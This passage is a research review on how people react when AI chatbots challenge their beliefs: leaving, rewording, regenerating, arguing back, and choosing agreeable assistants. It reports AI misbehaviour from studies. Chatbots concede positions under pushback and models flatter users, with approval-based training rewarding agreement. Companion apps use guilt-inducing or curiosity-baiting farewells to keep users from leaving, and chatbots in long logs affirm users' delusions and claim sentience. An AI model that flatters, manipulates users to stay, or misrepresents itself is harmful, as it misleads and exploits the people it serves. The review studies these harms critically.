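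Disagreement lowered people's satisfaction with the discussion by 0.8 points on a five-point scale when the chatbot was from their own party, and by about 0.4 when it was from the other party. But they wrote longer messages to a chatbot that disagreed, so they weren't trying to say as little as possible.

Only two people were excluded from the study for not completing it, too few for any meaningful difference in dropout between agreement and disagreement.

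Of the people whose chatbot had agreed with them, 19.5% didn't return for the follow-up survey, compared with 16.4% of those whose chatbot had disagreed. The difference is small enough to be chance, and we would expect the opposite if disagreement drove people away. But the researchers presented the follow-up as an unrelated study, and it didn't involve a chatbot, so someone who hated the first conversation would have had no particular reason to refuse.

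A better measure would be how many messages each person wrote before stopping. Kim and colleagues have released anonymised data containing all the variables they derived from the conversation logs, so other researchers should be able to compare the length of agreeing and disagreeing conversations. The lengths can't differ much because of the three-message limit, but since disagreement was assigned at random, any difference would be easy to interpret.

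### What keeps participants there

Low dropout could mean that people don't much mind an AI challenging their beliefs. Anger ratings from the disclosure study offer some support for this. Participants rated their anger during the conversation at 1.8 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. Anger was higher among people who started out opposed to the policy, but few people seem to have found the experience infuriating.

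The topics may partly explain why so few people left. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr assigned each person one of 60 policies at random, and participants rated the importance of theirs at about 43 out of 100. Arguing with someone about a policy they don't care much about is a weak test of whether they would stay while a chatbot attacked their religion or their view of a vaccine. The study by Kim and colleagues partly answers this objection, because people chose an issue that mattered to them and almost all of them still completed the study. But the most common choice was the economy, which is easier to discuss than abortion or guns.

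The chatbots were also very polite. Kim and colleagues instructed theirs to remain civil, and when they asked participants whether it had mostly agreed or disagreed with them, 42% of those assigned to a disagreeing chatbot didn't say it had disagreed. Many of these people saw no disagreement that could have prompted them to leave.

Something similar happened in *The AI's Poker Face*, where one version of the AI argued that feminism had not gone far enough, another argued that it had gone too far, and a third had no assigned position. On an 11-point scale, the first version moved opinion towards its side by 0.96 points and the second by 0.38. An automated analysis of the transcripts judged that each version avoided real confrontation, by validating or deflecting, in at least 87% of its conversations. The version arguing that feminism had gone too far addressed the stated reasons of only a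 quarter of the people who disagreed with it. People have less reason to leave when an AI avoids the argument, but they are also being challenged less than they would be in the conversations whose exit rates we want to know.

The 16,088 conversations in the attitude experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues came from 4,055 participants, about four each. Anyone who disliked the first conversation could decline to sign up for another, and this selection would not appear as attrition. Later conversations therefore come disproportionately from people who didn't mind the earlier ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's persuasive advantage over humans held in participants' first sessions, which suggests that selection doesn't explain it, but conversation length could still depend on who came back.

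Pay seems to be the main thing that keeps people from leaving, although none of these studies varied it. It explains why people who leave a chat at the first opportunity still complete the questionnaire. It also fits with participants waiting a minute and a half for each of the slowed AI's replies. But people in the attitude experiments typically stayed well past the two turns they needed for the fee, as participants had in the 2025 experiments. They might have continued because they felt obliged to the researchers or because they thought a person was typing at the other end.

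The low dropout rates therefore support the fairly narrow conclusion that polite disagreement from a chatbot rarely makes people give up a fee they have nearly earned. To find out what people do when they can leave without losing money, an experiment could pay everyone before the chat begins and remove the minimum number of turns. It could then randomly assign the AI to agree or disagree about something the person cares about, and record the turn at which each person leaves.

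## Changing the subject, rephrasing, regenerating and arguing back

A user can avoid most of an argument without leaving the conversation. For example, if an assistant helping with a speech corrects a claim about a vaccine, the user might ask for a funnier opening, type "ok", rephrase the claim, regenerate the answer, or tell the assistant it is wrong.

### Changing the subject and saying little

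Changing the subject is easy with an assistant because it generally answers the latest message. After the assistant challenges a claim about a vaccine, the person can write "now make the opening funnier". The assistant then works on the opening, and the vaccine may never come up again. A campaign's chatbot instructed to persuade is more likely to return to its topic, so the person has to change the subject again or leave.

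When a person responds to a correction about a vaccine by asking for a funnier opening, the request counts as one more turn in the log, although the person has read no more about the vaccine than someone who left after the correction.

When a person replies with only "ok", a persuasive chatbot will usually supply another argument, so more of the challenge appears on screen, whether or not the person reads it. But the reply gives no information about why they hold the belief, so the next argument may not address their reasons. Short messages are easy to count in a log but hard to interpret, since "ok" can mean boredom or agreement.

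Before the analysis, researchers sometimes remove participants who write very short messages. In a debate experiment, *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) excluded anyone whose messages averaged fewer than 40 characters.

These reactions prevent less persuasion when the AI's first reply has already persuaded the user. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested this with 903 American adults who believed a conspiracy theory. Some had a conversation with an AI that argued against the theory, some read a single message responding to their own reasons for believing it, and a control group chatted about an unrelated topic. The single message was not substantially less persuasive than the conversation.

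If this holds elsewhere, a person who reads the first reply carefully and then changes the subject has already received most of the challenge. But these participants had described their theory and their evidence for it beforehand, so the AI had plenty to answer in one message. An assistant correcting a passing remark in a draft speech has much less to respond to and may spend only a sentence on it.

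### Asking again for a different answer

The speechwriter could also ask for "a paragraph on parents' concerns about the vaccine". The new request doesn't raise the question of whether the vaccine causes the disease, so the assistant can write the paragraph without contradicting anyone. This can cut the challenge short, and may also leave the speechwriter with better material supporting the belief than they had at the start.

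When a person rewords a message, the log normally contains a second message that resembles the first. If the person edits the original message instead, some logs may keep only the edited version, omitting both the original and the AI's correction of it.

Most rewording probably has nothing to do with beliefs. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how people write stories with AI, cites earlier research which found that people normally edit their prompts repeatedly. They may reword a request to get a better story as well as to get a more agreeable answer.

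Regeneration gives the AI no hint of what was wrong with its answer. Because language models choose their words partly at random, the new answer may differ in wording and occasionally in substance. Suppose that one answer in ten supports the person's belief and that each attempt is independent. The chance of getting at least one supportive answer in *k* attempts is then

1 − 0.9^*k*,

which comes to 41% for five attempts. The one in ten is invented, and for a plainly false claim the real figure may be close to zero. Regeneration is most useful to someone avoiding a challenge when the model's answer to the question is unstable. Even then, a person who gets the friendly answer on the fifth attempt has had four unfriendly ones on the screen.

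The log studies below code the person's next message, so their rates leave out clicks on the regenerate button. A company that runs an assistant could count those clicks, but the total would mean little unless the company also knew what the rejected answers contained.

### Arguing back

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, gave people a reason to argue with ChatGPT. Each of the 2,144 American participants held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, was instructed to talk them out of that belief truthfully over three rounds of conversation.

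Before the chat, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group received no information about bias. A second read a general note that AI systems can be biased. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The fourth read the same warning, plus facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. This group also saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

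Without any information, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, a 28% reduction in persuasion (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The shorter partisan warning reduced persuasion by 23%, while the general note made no detectable difference. Without information, 34.4% of people abandoned the belief completely, compared with 22.1% with the strongest warning.

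The strongest warning also led people to write more in the chat and, according to a language model that compared pairs of transcripts, to argue more. DiGiuseppe and Robison found little sign that people brushed the AI's arguments aside. But everyone had three rounds to complete, so people who wanted to leave could do so only by abandoning the study. People who had seen the warning were also less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again, which suggests that some of them argued because they were already in the chat.

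The researchers randomized the warning but not the arguing, so the study doesn't establish that arguing back protected participants. The warning may have made people distrust the AI, and that distrust could have produced both the arguing and the resistance.

*Just the Facts* reports another experiment, in which Costello and colleagues told one group of conspiracy believers that the conversation would be a debate and another group that the AI would try to change their minds. Neither framing weakened the debunking effect. If arguing itself protected beliefs, the debate framing should have weakened the effect, assuming it made people argue more. But each group had only about 130 people, and the researchers had planned the study to detect a halving of the effect, so it could easily have missed a reduction of 28%.

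Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found roughly a halving when they warned British participants about a chatbot's intent, so the two results do seem to conflict. The subject matter may be one reason. Evidence can settle whether a conspiracy happened more readily than whether a policy is good, so a suspicious person has less room to discount evidence about a conspiracy. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also told participants that the chatbot was supposed to conceal its goal, which is a better reason for suspicion than learning that it has one.

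People can also argue against the AI itself without disputing its evidence. Wardle, Brown and Scales analyzed transcripts from the original 2024 DebunkBot experiment and found that resistance played a central role among the participants most invested in a conspiracy theory (*A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, 2026). Some of these people treated the chatbot as gullible. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another thought it accepted anything written down as the truth.

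An objection of this kind lets a person dismiss arguments the AI hasn't made yet. Someone who thinks the AI believes whatever officials publish doesn't need a separate answer to each official report. The AI usually responds to resistance by offering more evidence of the kind that person has already decided to ignore.

Wardle and colleagues quote examples without saying how common they were. One participant said they were sick of talking to "a pile of wires and electrical impulses" and told the chatbot to take a hike. Outside a paid study, that participant could have left instead. Paid experiments probably turn some exits into arguments, which would make people look more combative than they are when they can leave freely.

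### When the AI gives way

Arguing may also change what the AI says. Jiang and colleagues recruited 266 Americans for a debate experiment and assigned each person one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Two groups debated with GPT-4o, which had instructions to take the opposite side. In one of these groups, GPT-4o also had personal information about the participant. The third group read a statement opposing their view and could search the web. Participants in the chat groups had to debate for at least ten minutes and send at least five messages.

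The researchers compared opinions before and after the conversation on a five-point scale. To measure the AI's final position, they gave the model the conversation and asked it to rate its agreement and write an argument. This is a fair test of what the person would have faced if they had continued.

| Group | Average change in the person's position | Average change in the AI's position |
|---|---|---|
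| Written statement | 0.75 | None |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalized chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The differences between the groups of people were small enough to be due to chance. The AI moved substantially towards the people it was debating, usually ending up closer to neutral than to their side. In 89 of the 166 chats, the gap between the AI and the person narrowed mainly because the AI moved, and in 36 mainly because the person did.

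People "barely shifted", in the paper's words, compared with people who had read an opposing statement. All three groups faced a challenge to their view, so the experiment shows only that ten minutes of debate added little to a written challenge. It doesn't show that people can't be moved, and it doesn't contradict the large effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, because their control group had a non-political chat. The reported changes count movement in either direction, so part of each change is noise. The three groups also add up to 249 people, although the paper gives a total of 259.

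People could shift the AI without a brilliant argument. A language model coded the transcripts and judged that the AI changed its stance after about 40% of the messages in which people reasoned step by step, appealed to emotion or told a personal story. Participants noticed that the gap between their views and the AI's had narrowed, but underestimated by how much. Someone who makes this mistake could believe that their view had survived determined opposition when the AI had conceded much of its case.

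Arguing until the AI gives way is worse for persuasion than changing the subject, because the person may see the challenge withdrawn rather than just stop hearing it. How often this happens now is uncertain, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and other models may be less likely to give way.

### How often people push back in everyday chats

Public chat logs show what people do when they aren't paid to stay in the conversation. The best known is WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their chats. The original release contains 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), and a later version extends to July 2025.

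Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, searched the later version for replies in which the assistant clearly disputed or endorsed a position the person had stated as their own. A language model then coded the person's next message. The main comparison covers 855 challenges and 922 endorsements.

| Next message, among people who replied | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
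|---|---|---|
| Doubted or rejected what the assistant said, or insisted on their own position | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| Said the assistant had misread the request ("I meant ...") | 5.7% | 2.8% |
| Acknowledged the reply | 2.1% | 5.5% |

Between 6% and 10% changed the subject. Even after a clear challenge, about six in ten of the people who replied did none of these things, and presumably most of them carried on with what they were doing.

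The endorsement column shows that about 8% of people push back even when the assistant has just agreed with them, so only the other 12 points or so of pushback after a challenge could be a reaction to the disagreement. Huang also reports that people left slightly more often after a challenge. In a random sample of 300 cases, with people who left counted as not pushing back, the rates drop to 14.0% after a challenge and 6.7% after an endorsement.

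The 20.5% rate applies to unusually explicit disagreement, because the search selected the replies that looked most like challenges. In a random sample of 50 challenges, only 8% to 10% of people pushed back, with an uncertainty range of about 2% to 22%. Mild disagreement may provoke hardly more pushback than agreement does. But the model that coded the messages detected only about 45% of the disagreements in a separate test set, so all these rates could be too low.

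People pushed back only slightly less often when another automated check judged the assistant's challenge correct (19.3%) than when it judged the challenge incorrect (23.8%). A different model's labels on a smaller sample gave a wider gap (14% and 27%). Some of the "incorrect" challenges were unwarranted refusals or objections to a request, so the category doesn't only cover challenges to beliefs.

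### Why overall rates are a poor guide

Much larger counts of pushback exist, but they mostly measure something other than reactions to having a belief challenged. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, coded 489,283 replies from WildChat and ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations. When people responded to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% of their replies asked the assistant to support its answer or disputed it (25.2% in WildChat alone).

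That is higher than the 20.5% Huang found after an explicit challenge to the person's own position. The two studies define their categories differently, but the comparison shows that people do a lot of checking and disputing even when no belief is at stake, many of them just to get a usable answer.

The definitions also obscure some relevant reactions. Biswas and Lin exclude unrelated replies and ambiguous acknowledgements, so the percentages omit many people who change the subject or type "ok". Someone who ignores a correction and proceeds with the task counts as accepting the answer.

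Other studies suggest that ordinary dissatisfaction is the main cause of follow-up messages. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports feedback, which includes praise, in 485 of the first 1,000 WildChat conversations with more than one turn, and in 454 conversations in a similar sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people compare models. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), participants said that 30% of their conversations with follow-up messages had failed at the task, compared with 12% of those without. Coding had the highest rate of follow-ups, at 80%. A programmer who repeatedly writes "still wrong" is asking for working code rather than defending a belief.

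*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere. People mostly complained about answers they had received. Automated counts of feedback can be rough. On conversations that the researchers had coded by hand, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages containing feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained any.

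The people in the logs are unusual too. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that WildChat has a disproportionate number of power users. Visitors to the LMSYS website came to evaluate models, so arguing with one may be part of the evaluation. Transcripts also usually don't show why a conversation ended, a limitation that *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) notes for WildChat.

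Huang had language models play the person in the same conversations, but they didn't accurately reproduce how real people responded to disagreement. The main simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time whether the assistant had disagreed or agreed. Two others responded to disagreement more like real people, but pushed back far more often than real people did. None of the simulators changed the subject, probably because of how their instructions were written.

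### How to code reactions to a belief challenge

A belief-specific rate now exists for pushback, from one dataset with automated labels. The log studies above provide no such rate for regeneration, or for rewording intended to get a friendlier answer. Better coding could produce both:

1. Find replies that dispute something the person has stated as their own belief. Code refusals, corrections of the person's code and complaints about style separately.
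2. Match each one with a reply that endorses a stated belief, on a similar topic, at a similar point in the conversation and from the same model.
3. Record what the person did next, including leaving. This requires the regenerated answers and edited messages that a transcript may omit, with the times at which they occurred.
4. For rewording, record whether the new message drops the disputed claim, takes it for granted or asks about it again. Only the first two avoid the challenge.
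5. For pushback, record its target. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) offers a starting point with six types of challenge to an AI, including factual correction, requests for a source and attacks on its competence. The complaint that DebunkBot was gullible belongs with the last of these.
6. Code the AI's following reply as holding its position, softening it, reversing it or moving on.
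7. Have two people independently code a sample that includes messages the software did not flag, so that missed cases show up.

The measure of interest for each reaction is its rate after a challenge minus its rate after a matched endorsement. This comparison accounts for users who would have reacted that way anyway, but matching can't remove every difference because assistants tend to dispute different beliefs from the ones they endorse.

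The samples would need to be larger than the current ones. If ordinary disagreement provokes pushback 10% of the time and agreement does so 8% of the time, researchers would need about 3,200 conversations of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Huang's main comparison had around 900 of each.

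## Whether people return, switch to another AI or are kept from leaving

People who push back on a correction, or reword a question until the answer suits them, are still using the assistant. Others finish the conversation politely and decide not to raise that subject with an AI again. The decision doesn't appear in a transcript, but it may reduce persuasion more than leaving early does, because the effect of a single conversation tends to fade.

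### What people say they will do next

Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes an experiment in which Atamer, Pinto and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked 482 American adults about returning to an AI. Each participant considered one of three hypothetical dilemmas with no objectively right answer: a conflict between a partner and the family, whether to forgive a partner who cheated, or whether to tell a group of friends that they wanted something different. Participants made a choice, rated how strongly they believed in it, and read an AI response that either agreed with their reasoning or challenged it.

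People became more confident in the choice they had already made when the AI agreed with them, but not significantly less confident when it disagreed. Disagreement did make them more likely to see the AI as machine-like and bad at understanding emotions, and less interested in using AI for similar conversations.

The challenge therefore had no clear effect on people's views and made a second attempt less likely. But the study could have missed a small drop in confidence, and people were judging whether to forgive an imaginary partner, which evidence can't settle.

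*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with people or flatter them too readily. The experiments involved a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all four disputes. Participants read a reply that either defended the poster's behavior or sided with the forum.

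The third experiment was closer to ordinary use. Its 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as one about excluding someone, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers instructed the model to treat the person's actions as justified in some conversations and unjustified in others.

In an earlier draft with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked participants how likely they would be to use the AI for similar questions in the future, on a scale from 1 to 7. After the live chat, people who had talked to the flattering version gave ratings 0.61 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.88), an increase of 13%. The increase was also 13% in the first of the two reading experiments.

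If 0.61 points is a 13% increase, the average for the disapproving version was about 4.7, which is above the middle of the scale. On average, people still leaned slightly towards using the AI again after eight turns of responses critical of their behaviour.

The experiments had no neutral version, so the gap could mean that flattery attracts people, that disapproval repels them, or both. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. They also checked that their flattering version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Because that version resembles the assistants people were already using, the gap is a rough estimate of how much less willing people would be to return if a developer switched to consistent disapproval.

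The lack of a neutral version also helps explain an apparent conflict with the Michigan study. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had talked to the disapproving AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had talked to the flattering one. The disapproving AI may have persuaded people they were at fault. Alternatively, if flattery made people more certain that they were right, as agreement did in the Michigan study, it could have produced the whole gap by discouraging apologies.

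### Why willingness to return isn't the same as returning

These experiments measured what people said they would do, and none recorded whether anyone came back. Participants answered a few minutes after the AI had praised or criticized them, when their feelings about it were probably strongest. A week later, someone who needs help with a spreadsheet may open the same assistant without thinking about the argument.

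The questions were about similar conversations, not about using the AI in general. A person could therefore answer "unlikely" and still use the assistant every day for work, but never again mention their marriage or their views on vaccines. The company's count of active users would not fall, even though the assistant could no longer challenge the person's beliefs on those subjects.

Participants in the live chat also received $4 for completing a 20-minute study, so some answers may have come from people who would otherwise have left after the first reply.

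The political experiments also didn't measure whether people return to an AI that challenges their beliefs. DiGiuseppe and Robison asked only about intentions, and Kim and colleagues invited people back to a survey with no chatbot in it.

A better experiment would give people free access to an assistant for several weeks and randomly assign some to a version that disputes mistaken claims more often. The researchers could then count the days each person returned and record the subjects they raised. Recording subjects matters because people with the disputing version might return as often as the others but stop mentioning politics, which a count of visits alone would not show.

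### Choosing an AI that agrees

People who dislike an assistant's answer can also take the question to another assistant. In research on news audiences, selective exposure means people's tendency to choose sources that fit their existing views. They may do this because they enjoy having their views confirmed or because they want to avoid being contradicted. An AI user who wants confirmation would look for a more agreeable assistant, while one who wants to avoid contradiction might stop discussing the subject with any AI.

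Cheng and colleagues attribute the appeal of flattery to the first motive. People like to think of themselves as generous, honorable and moral, and a flattering reply supports that view without requiring them to change anything.

Selective exposure could be weaker with AI assistants than with newspapers. People often know a newspaper's political leaning before they open it, but they may not know how an assistant will respond to their argument until they ask. But it takes only a minute to paste the same question into three assistants and keep the answer they like best.

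People who do this may not realize they are avoiding disagreement. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the flattering AI as "objective," "fair" or "honest." The earlier draft reports that they mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had talked to the disapproving version. Someone could therefore switch to a more flattering assistant because they sincerely believe it gives better advice.

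A more direct way to study this is to let people choose between AIs that take different positions, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) does. Participants complete a questionnaire about their values and then read about eight dilemmas. For each dilemma, they see replies from three AI advisors side by side and choose which advisor they would want to ask. They then pick an overall favorite and do concrete tasks, such as writing an apology, donating to charity or screening job candidates, which test whether the preference carries over.

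The study's subtitle separates agreement with a person's decision from agreement with their reasoning, a distinction that could matter when an AI challenges someone's beliefs. For example, a parent who refuses a vaccine out of concern for their child might leave an AI that starts by telling them to trust the authorities, but keep listening to one that starts from the same concern and concludes that the child should be vaccinated.

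Choosing between replies on a screen is much easier than changing provider, which can mean paying for another subscription or giving up an assistant that remembers earlier conversations. The choice in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* also concerns personal values, so it can't show how many people change provider because they object to a company's politics. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment can't show this either. Its warning about OpenAI's head might well prompt a switch, but participants had no other assistant to choose.

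### How user approval can train an assistant to agree

If disagreement makes people less willing to return, companies have a reason to reduce it. They can do so without anyone deciding that the assistant should flatter people, because a common way of training assistants uses people's approval:

1. People compare answers or rate them, for example with a thumbs-up button.
2. The developer trains a second model to predict which answers people will rate highly.
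3. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that it produces more answers of the kind the second model scores highly.

If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, training a model on their ratings rewards agreement as well as accuracy. Participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. Those ratings weren't used to train a model, but similar ratings from real users would push one toward agreement.

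An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably contributed to the problem by favoring agreeable answers. The update combined several changes, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

Even without that update, leading models often took the user's side. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 of them on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum, all by people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The forum's readers can be wrong about who is to blame, but the result suggests that many people who could have been challenged never were.

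Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it encourages people to use their products. OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update is a partial counterexample. Users gave higher ratings to responses that agreed with them, but the flattery became obvious enough to embarrass the company. Milder flattery is less likely to cause a public reaction, so public pressure may correct only the worst cases.

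### What companion apps do when someone says goodbye

An app can also try to stop people from leaving after they say they want to go. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied this in apps that offer friendship, romance or emotional support. Many of these apps make money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, so longer use can bring in more revenue.

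People said goodbye in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a well-being app, and in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with an older chatbot called Cleverbot. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

The researchers then used GPT-4o to play the user in 200 conversations with each of six apps. After four exchanges, the simulated user sent a goodbye message. Two people coded the app's reply for tactics such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or ignoring the goodbye.

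Five of the six apps used at least one such tactic, in an average of 37.4% of their replies. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, Flourish, used none. The users were simulated and every conversation was short, so these figures apply to new users. The apps may respond differently to someone who has used them for months.

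To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes. Participants then chose one of three goodbye messages to send. The researchers randomly assigned the companion's reply. Participants could then end the conversation or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average number of further messages | Average further time |
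|---|---|---|
| Good wishes for a calm and peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| A plea to stay because the companion needs the person | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Surprise that the person is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| A pretend grab of the arm and a refusal to let go | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| A hint that the companion has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

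All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply did. According to the paper's abstract, the tactics increased engagement by up to 14 times, but from a very small baseline. The most effective tactic, the hint, added about 82 seconds.

People who kept writing after a manipulative reply usually still meant to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone had written at least one more message after such a reply. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were going. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol." Many people were being polite, and some were annoyed.

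The hint worked differently. In that group, everyone whose continued conversation the researchers read showed curiosity, often by asking what the companion wanted to say. The statistical analysis also linked the hint's effect to curiosity, and linked the extra messages people sent after all five tactics to anger. It found no sign that guilt or enjoyment kept people there, even though some of the companion's messages seemed designed to cause guilt. People rated their emotions after they had finished chatting, so these ratings are weaker evidence than the differences in the table, which come from random assignment.

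The experiment didn't include anyone who had decided to leave because the AI challenged a belief. The researchers told participants when to say goodbye, and some may have been happy to continue. Others had a reason to finish quickly, because they didn't know the researchers would pay a small bonus for the extra time. It's hard to say how the tactics would work on someone who is angry about a political argument.

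A persuasive chatbot could nevertheless use the hint when someone says goodbye in the middle of an argument. The person might ask to hear the "one more thing," which could be the chatbot's best evidence. This would reach only people who announce that they are leaving, and those who leave because they feel insulted may be especially likely to close the window without saying anything. If 11.5% of conversations contained a goodbye, as on Flourish, and the hint added 3.4 messages to each of those, the average across all conversations would rise by about 0.4 messages.

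Tactics that delay an exit may also discourage a return. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using an app and to speak badly of it, and that needy or coercive messages had the strongest effect. These are also stated intentions, but if people act on them, an app that prolongs one conversation could lose many later ones.

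### Very long conversations with people who became deluded

Some people stay in conversations for much longer than experiments allow. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who were reportedly harmed psychologically by using chatbots. All of their logs showed signs of delusional thinking, such as a belief that the chatbot was conscious or that the person and the chatbot had made an impossible scientific discovery together. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o.

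Language models coded the messages for 28 features, and 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. The chatbots sometimes dismissed counterevidence when someone raised it. In these conversations, the chatbots often protected a mistaken belief from challenge, whereas DebunkBot challenges such beliefs.

The researchers then looked at what predicted longer conversations. They recorded whether each message had a given feature and how many messages followed it, adjusting for how far through the conversation it came. Messages expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, were followed on average by more than twice as many messages as those that didn't. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient were followed by over 50% more messages than those without this feature.

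It's tempting to conclude that these messages kept people talking, but the analysis can't establish that. Suppose that a message comes halfway through a conversation. If the whole conversation has 1,000 messages, 500 remain, and if it has 14 messages, seven remain. More generally,

messages remaining = total messages × (1 − share of the conversation already completed).

Once researchers adjust for the share of a conversation already completed, any feature that is more common in long conversations will predict more remaining messages. Romantic messages could show this pattern because they make people stay, or because people who were already attached to the chatbot both talk for longer and express more romantic interest.

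After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot in the study was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. This makes the second explanation plausible, since the user's feelings may have shaped both what the chatbot wrote and how long the user stayed. Both explanations could be true, with the user's and the chatbot's messages encouraging each other.

The study also can't show whether a chatbot's declarations of love usually prolong a conversation or end it. All 19 participants had stayed long enough to report harm, or for a family member to report it. Researchers would need to compare them with people who received the same messages, found them ridiculous and left, but the data doesn't include those people.

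The language model's coding was also imperfect. It agreed with the majority of human coders 77.9% of the time overall, but barely more often than chance on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities. Moore and colleagues describe their results as correlations and call for research that can test causes. Researchers could do part of this safely, as in the farewell experiment, by randomly assigning people one harmless message and seeing what they do next. They couldn't ethically encourage someone's delusion for months.

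### Exit rates change when the system changes

An exit rate describes how people respond to a particular system, so it isn't a fixed measure of how well people tolerate disagreement. In the audit of companion apps, one app tried to keep the user from leaving after more than half of goodbyes, while another never did. Those two apps could have different exit rates even if the same people used both.

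The same product can also change from one week to the next. Measurements of how people reacted to ChatGPT in late April 2025 could have differed before, during and after the withdrawn update, although all three versions had the same name. Reports of exit rates should therefore give the date, the exact model version and any instructions the developer gave the model about disagreeing with people or responding to a goodbye.

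Even then, a low exit rate doesn't show that people are listening to challenges. If a developer changes an assistant so that it disputes half as many mistaken claims, and people react to each dispute as they did before, disagreement will cause half as many exits. The assistant will seem better at keeping people in the conversation, but only because it tells more of them that they're right. An assistant that gives way when people argue could show the same misleading improvement. To find out whether people have become more tolerant of disagreement, researchers need to record how often the assistant challenges people and whether it maintains its position, as well as how many people leave.

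## Measuring persuasion when participants may leave

Letting people leave the chat freely makes an experiment more realistic, but its results are harder to interpret. Although researchers assign the challenge at random, participants choose how much of it they hear. If the analysis includes only those who finish, the challenged and unchallenged groups may no longer contain the same kinds of people.

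### How leaving distorts the result

Suppose that 200 people believe a false claim, and researchers randomly assign half of them to talk to a chatbot that disputes it. Each half has 50 persuadable people, who rate their belief at 70 out of 100, and 50 stubborn people, who rate it at 90. The conversation lowers the persuadable people's belief by 10 points and doesn't change the stubborn people's, but 30 of the stubborn people get annoyed and leave before answering the final question.

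| | Control group | Challenged group |
|---|---|---|
| Final belief of persuadable people | 70 | 60 |
| Final belief of stubborn people | 90 | 90 |
| Persuadable people who answer | 50 | 50 |
| Stubborn people who answer | 50 | 20 |
| Average of the answers | 80 | 68.6 |

The chatbot lowered belief by 5 points on average across all 100 people it challenged, and by 7.1 points among the 70 who stayed. The drop appears to be 11.4 points because the comparison omits the 30 people with high ratings who left the chatbot group but still counts similar people in the other group.

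If the researchers had recorded everyone's belief beforehand, they could compare changes instead of final ratings. In this example they would get 7.1 points, the right answer for those who stayed. But that works only because nobody here changes their mind without the challenge. In a real study, people's answers also drift for other reasons, and those who leave might have drifted differently from those who stay.

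A chatbot can also look less persuasive than it is if the people who leave before answering the final question are the ones it convinced.

### Asking everyone for a final answer

The best remedy is to let people leave the chat but still ask for their final attitude. If the 30 stubborn people in the example had answered, the challenged group would have averaged 75 and the control group 80. That 5-point difference is the true average effect.

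The intention-to-treat effect compares the groups as they were randomly assigned, so it stays unbiased however many people abandon the chat, as long as they still answer the final question.

A researcher may also want to know what the conversation does to those who take part in it. The two effects are related:

intention-to-treat effect = (share who engage × effect on them) + (share who don't × effect on them)

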